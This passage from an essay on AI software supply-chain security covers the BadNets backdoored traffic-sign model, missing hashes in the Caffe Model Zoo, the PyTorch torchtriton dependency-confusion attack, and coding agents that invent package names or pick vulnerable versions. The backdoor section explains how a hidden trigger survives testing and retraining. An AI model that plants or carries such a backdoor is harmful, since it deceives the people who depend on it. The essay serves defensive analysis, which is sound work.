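| PyTorch's test version is compromised, December 2022 | About 100 million | About 44% |
| XZ backdoor becomes public, March 2024 | Under 144 million | At least 20% |

GitHub's developer count is an imperfect measure, though, because it includes anyone with an account, even students who signed up for one course and never came back. One person can have several accounts, and a programmer with twenty years' experience can open a first one today. The people who design model hubs and tool protocols are probably more experienced than the average account holder, so the share of newcomers among them could be much lower.

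The calculation also shows only how many people must learn a lesson second-hand, not how many don't know it. Few engineers working today were alive when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, but engineering students still learn why it fell. Having many newcomers is a problem mainly when a field has no reliable way to teach them, and AI has grown too quickly for courses and professional standards to keep up easily.

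### A warning from 2017

More than three years before the SolarWinds breach became public, researchers told machine-learning developers to learn from software supply chains. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that someone who trains a model for other people can hide a backdoor in it. They trained a model to recognise American traffic signs but to misread a stop sign with a small sticker on it. When the sticker was a yellow square, the model labelled about 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it would probably not have noticed the backdoor.

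The backdoor also persisted after retraining. When the researchers adapted the model to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images but 61.6% on images with the trigger. They lowered accuracy on images with the trigger to 45.1% by strengthening the parts of the network that responded to it, which also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by a few points.

Gu and colleagues then looked at how people obtained models. The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a web page listing 39 models for Caffe, an early deep-learning library. Each entry linked to a description that could include a download address and a hash. Twenty-two descriptions had no hash, and another model's published hash didn't match its file. That model had 24 user comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

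The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker's replacement file would have caused the same mismatch between file and hash. Caffe's download program checked the hash, but people who downloaded the file by hand could easily skip the check.

*BadNets* urged developers to apply the lessons of software supply-chain security and recommended that model collections require digital signatures. Six years later, hardly any commits on Hugging Face were signed. The paper became well known among AI security researchers, mostly for its work on backdoors, but its advice on distributing models seems to have had much less effect. The lack of signatures is hard to call forgetting, because model hubs had never required them.

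The hash check is a better candidate for a lesson the field lost. Caffe's download program had one in 2017. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of hash checks in the common ways that projects load flagged models today. But many of those projects' developers probably never used Caffe, so the check could have disappeared because people moved to newer libraries, without anyone forgetting why it was there.

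### Dependency confusion reaches PyTorch

In December 2022, an attacker successfully used dependency confusion against PyTorch, nearly two years after Alex Birsan had described the technique. PyTorch publishes a test version every night for people who want the latest features. That version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so the attacker registered it there.

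The recommended installation command made Python's package manager search both places. People who used it to install the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package. When a program imported the package, the malware collected SSH keys, details of the computer and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. People downloaded the malicious package more than 2,000 times. PyTorch's ordinary releases were safe.

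PyTorch's maintainers quickly renamed their package and registered the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. The fix was easy, which suggests that they would have made it earlier if they had thought of it. But they may also have acted because the public breach threatened the project's reputation.

Birsan's research had been widely publicized, so some people who worked on PyTorch had very likely heard of it. But they could know about the attack and still not notice that a new package name exposed their project to it. Every project had to make that connection for itself, because Python's package manager still allowed the dangerous combination of sources. If the package manager had refused to install a package whose name appeared in two sources until the user chose one, PyTorch's maintainers would not have needed to remember the attack.

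Ordinary software projects also repeat mistakes, and rapid growth in AI can't be the main reason. Attackers moved the version tags of a popular GitHub action in March 2025, and the same trick worked against Trivy a year later, even though Trivy's developer is a security company.

### What coding agents remember

Many newcomers now learn from a coding agent, or let the agent do the work. GitHub reports that nearly 80% of new users try its Copilot assistant in their first week. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). If agents choose dependencies well, they could pass on lessons that their users never learned.

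For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), an early study of package names invented by models, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. They also took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same invented name came back every time.

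Attackers can register a package name that models often invent and wait for someone to install it. But Spracklen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, which answered from memory. An agent that looks up a package before installing it should make fewer of these mistakes, although a lookup won't help once an attacker has registered the name.

Models can invent version numbers too. Early in 2026 Sonatype, which sells tools for managing dependencies, reported that when GPT-5 had no live registry data, nearly 28% of the upgrades it recommended were to versions that did not exist. An invented version normally just makes the installation fail. It is less dangerous than an invented name because only the package's publisher can release a new version.

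Agents working in real projects specify dependency versions more often than models that people simply ask for code, which rarely mention them. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 proposed changes and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. When agents did add one, they specified a version 75% of the time. That figure comes from only about 350 changes, and specifying a version is a weaker safeguard than pinning by hash.

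An analysis of 117,062 dependency changes, published in early 2026, found that AI agents picked a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. Of the vulnerable versions that agents picked, 36.8% could be fixed only by moving to a new major version, which may break existing code, compared with 12.9% of those that people picked.

Part of the difference may be that people make many updates specifically to fix vulnerabilities. The results are still consistent with agents relying on what they learned in training. General advice, such as specifying a version, stays correct for years, but advice about which version is safe can become wrong the day after training ends if someone discovers a new flaw.

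Agents can therefore retain a lesson but apply it using outdated facts. Agent developers could fix much of this by having agents check a vulnerability database before adding or updating a package. One such change would reach millions of users, including people who had never heard of the event-stream or SolarWinds breaches. Users may still reject good advice, as one project's maintainers did at first when GitHub's Copilot agent proposed pinning their container images.

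### Forgotten, never learned or ignored

When people repeat a mistake, it is hard to tell from outside whether they forgot the lesson, never heard it, got used to the risk or decided that a safeguard wasn't worthwhile. Records from before the incident could help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | What earlier records would show |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | The team once used the safeguard and dropped it, perhaps after staff left or a new system replaced the old one |
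| The lesson never arrived | Nobody mentions the risk in design notes, training or code reviews |
| Normalisation of deviance | People report the risk repeatedly and treat it as less serious each time |
| A decision based on cost | Somebody names the risk and the team postpones or rejects the safeguard |

By this standard, the public record contains hardly any clear cases of forgetting in AI. The designers of the Model Context Protocol, for example, knew they were leaving out standard authentication. With pickle, the explanation seems to differ from person to person. Hugging Face had accepted the danger, but many other machine-learning developers had apparently never heard of it.

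A lesson can also fail to spread within one company, as GitHub's uneven handling of repository names suggests. The npm team may not have known that GitHub was adding permanent repository IDs elsewhere, or may have known and given the work a low priority. Only internal messages from that period could show which explanation is right.

Records will often be missing or private, but researchers could also run experiments. In 2014, after a flaw called Heartbleed exposed secrets on a large share of the world's web servers, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of network operators that their systems were still vulnerable. Roughly a week later, about 39.5% of that group had patched, compared with 26.8% of a group they had not yet warned. Some operators had therefore left their systems unpatched because they didn't know they were vulnerable, even though the flaw had been very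 widely reported. But most of the operators who were warned still hadn't patched within the week.

The same method would work for AI. Researchers could find public projects that load a model without pinning it and divide them at random into three groups. One would receive a short explanation of the risk, another the explanation and a finished code change, and the third nothing until later. If the explanation alone led most projects to pin their models, ignorance would be the main obstacle. If only the finished change worked, effort would matter more. Comparing maintainers who had worked through an earlier breach with those who had not would show whether experience makes a difference and whether that effect fades.
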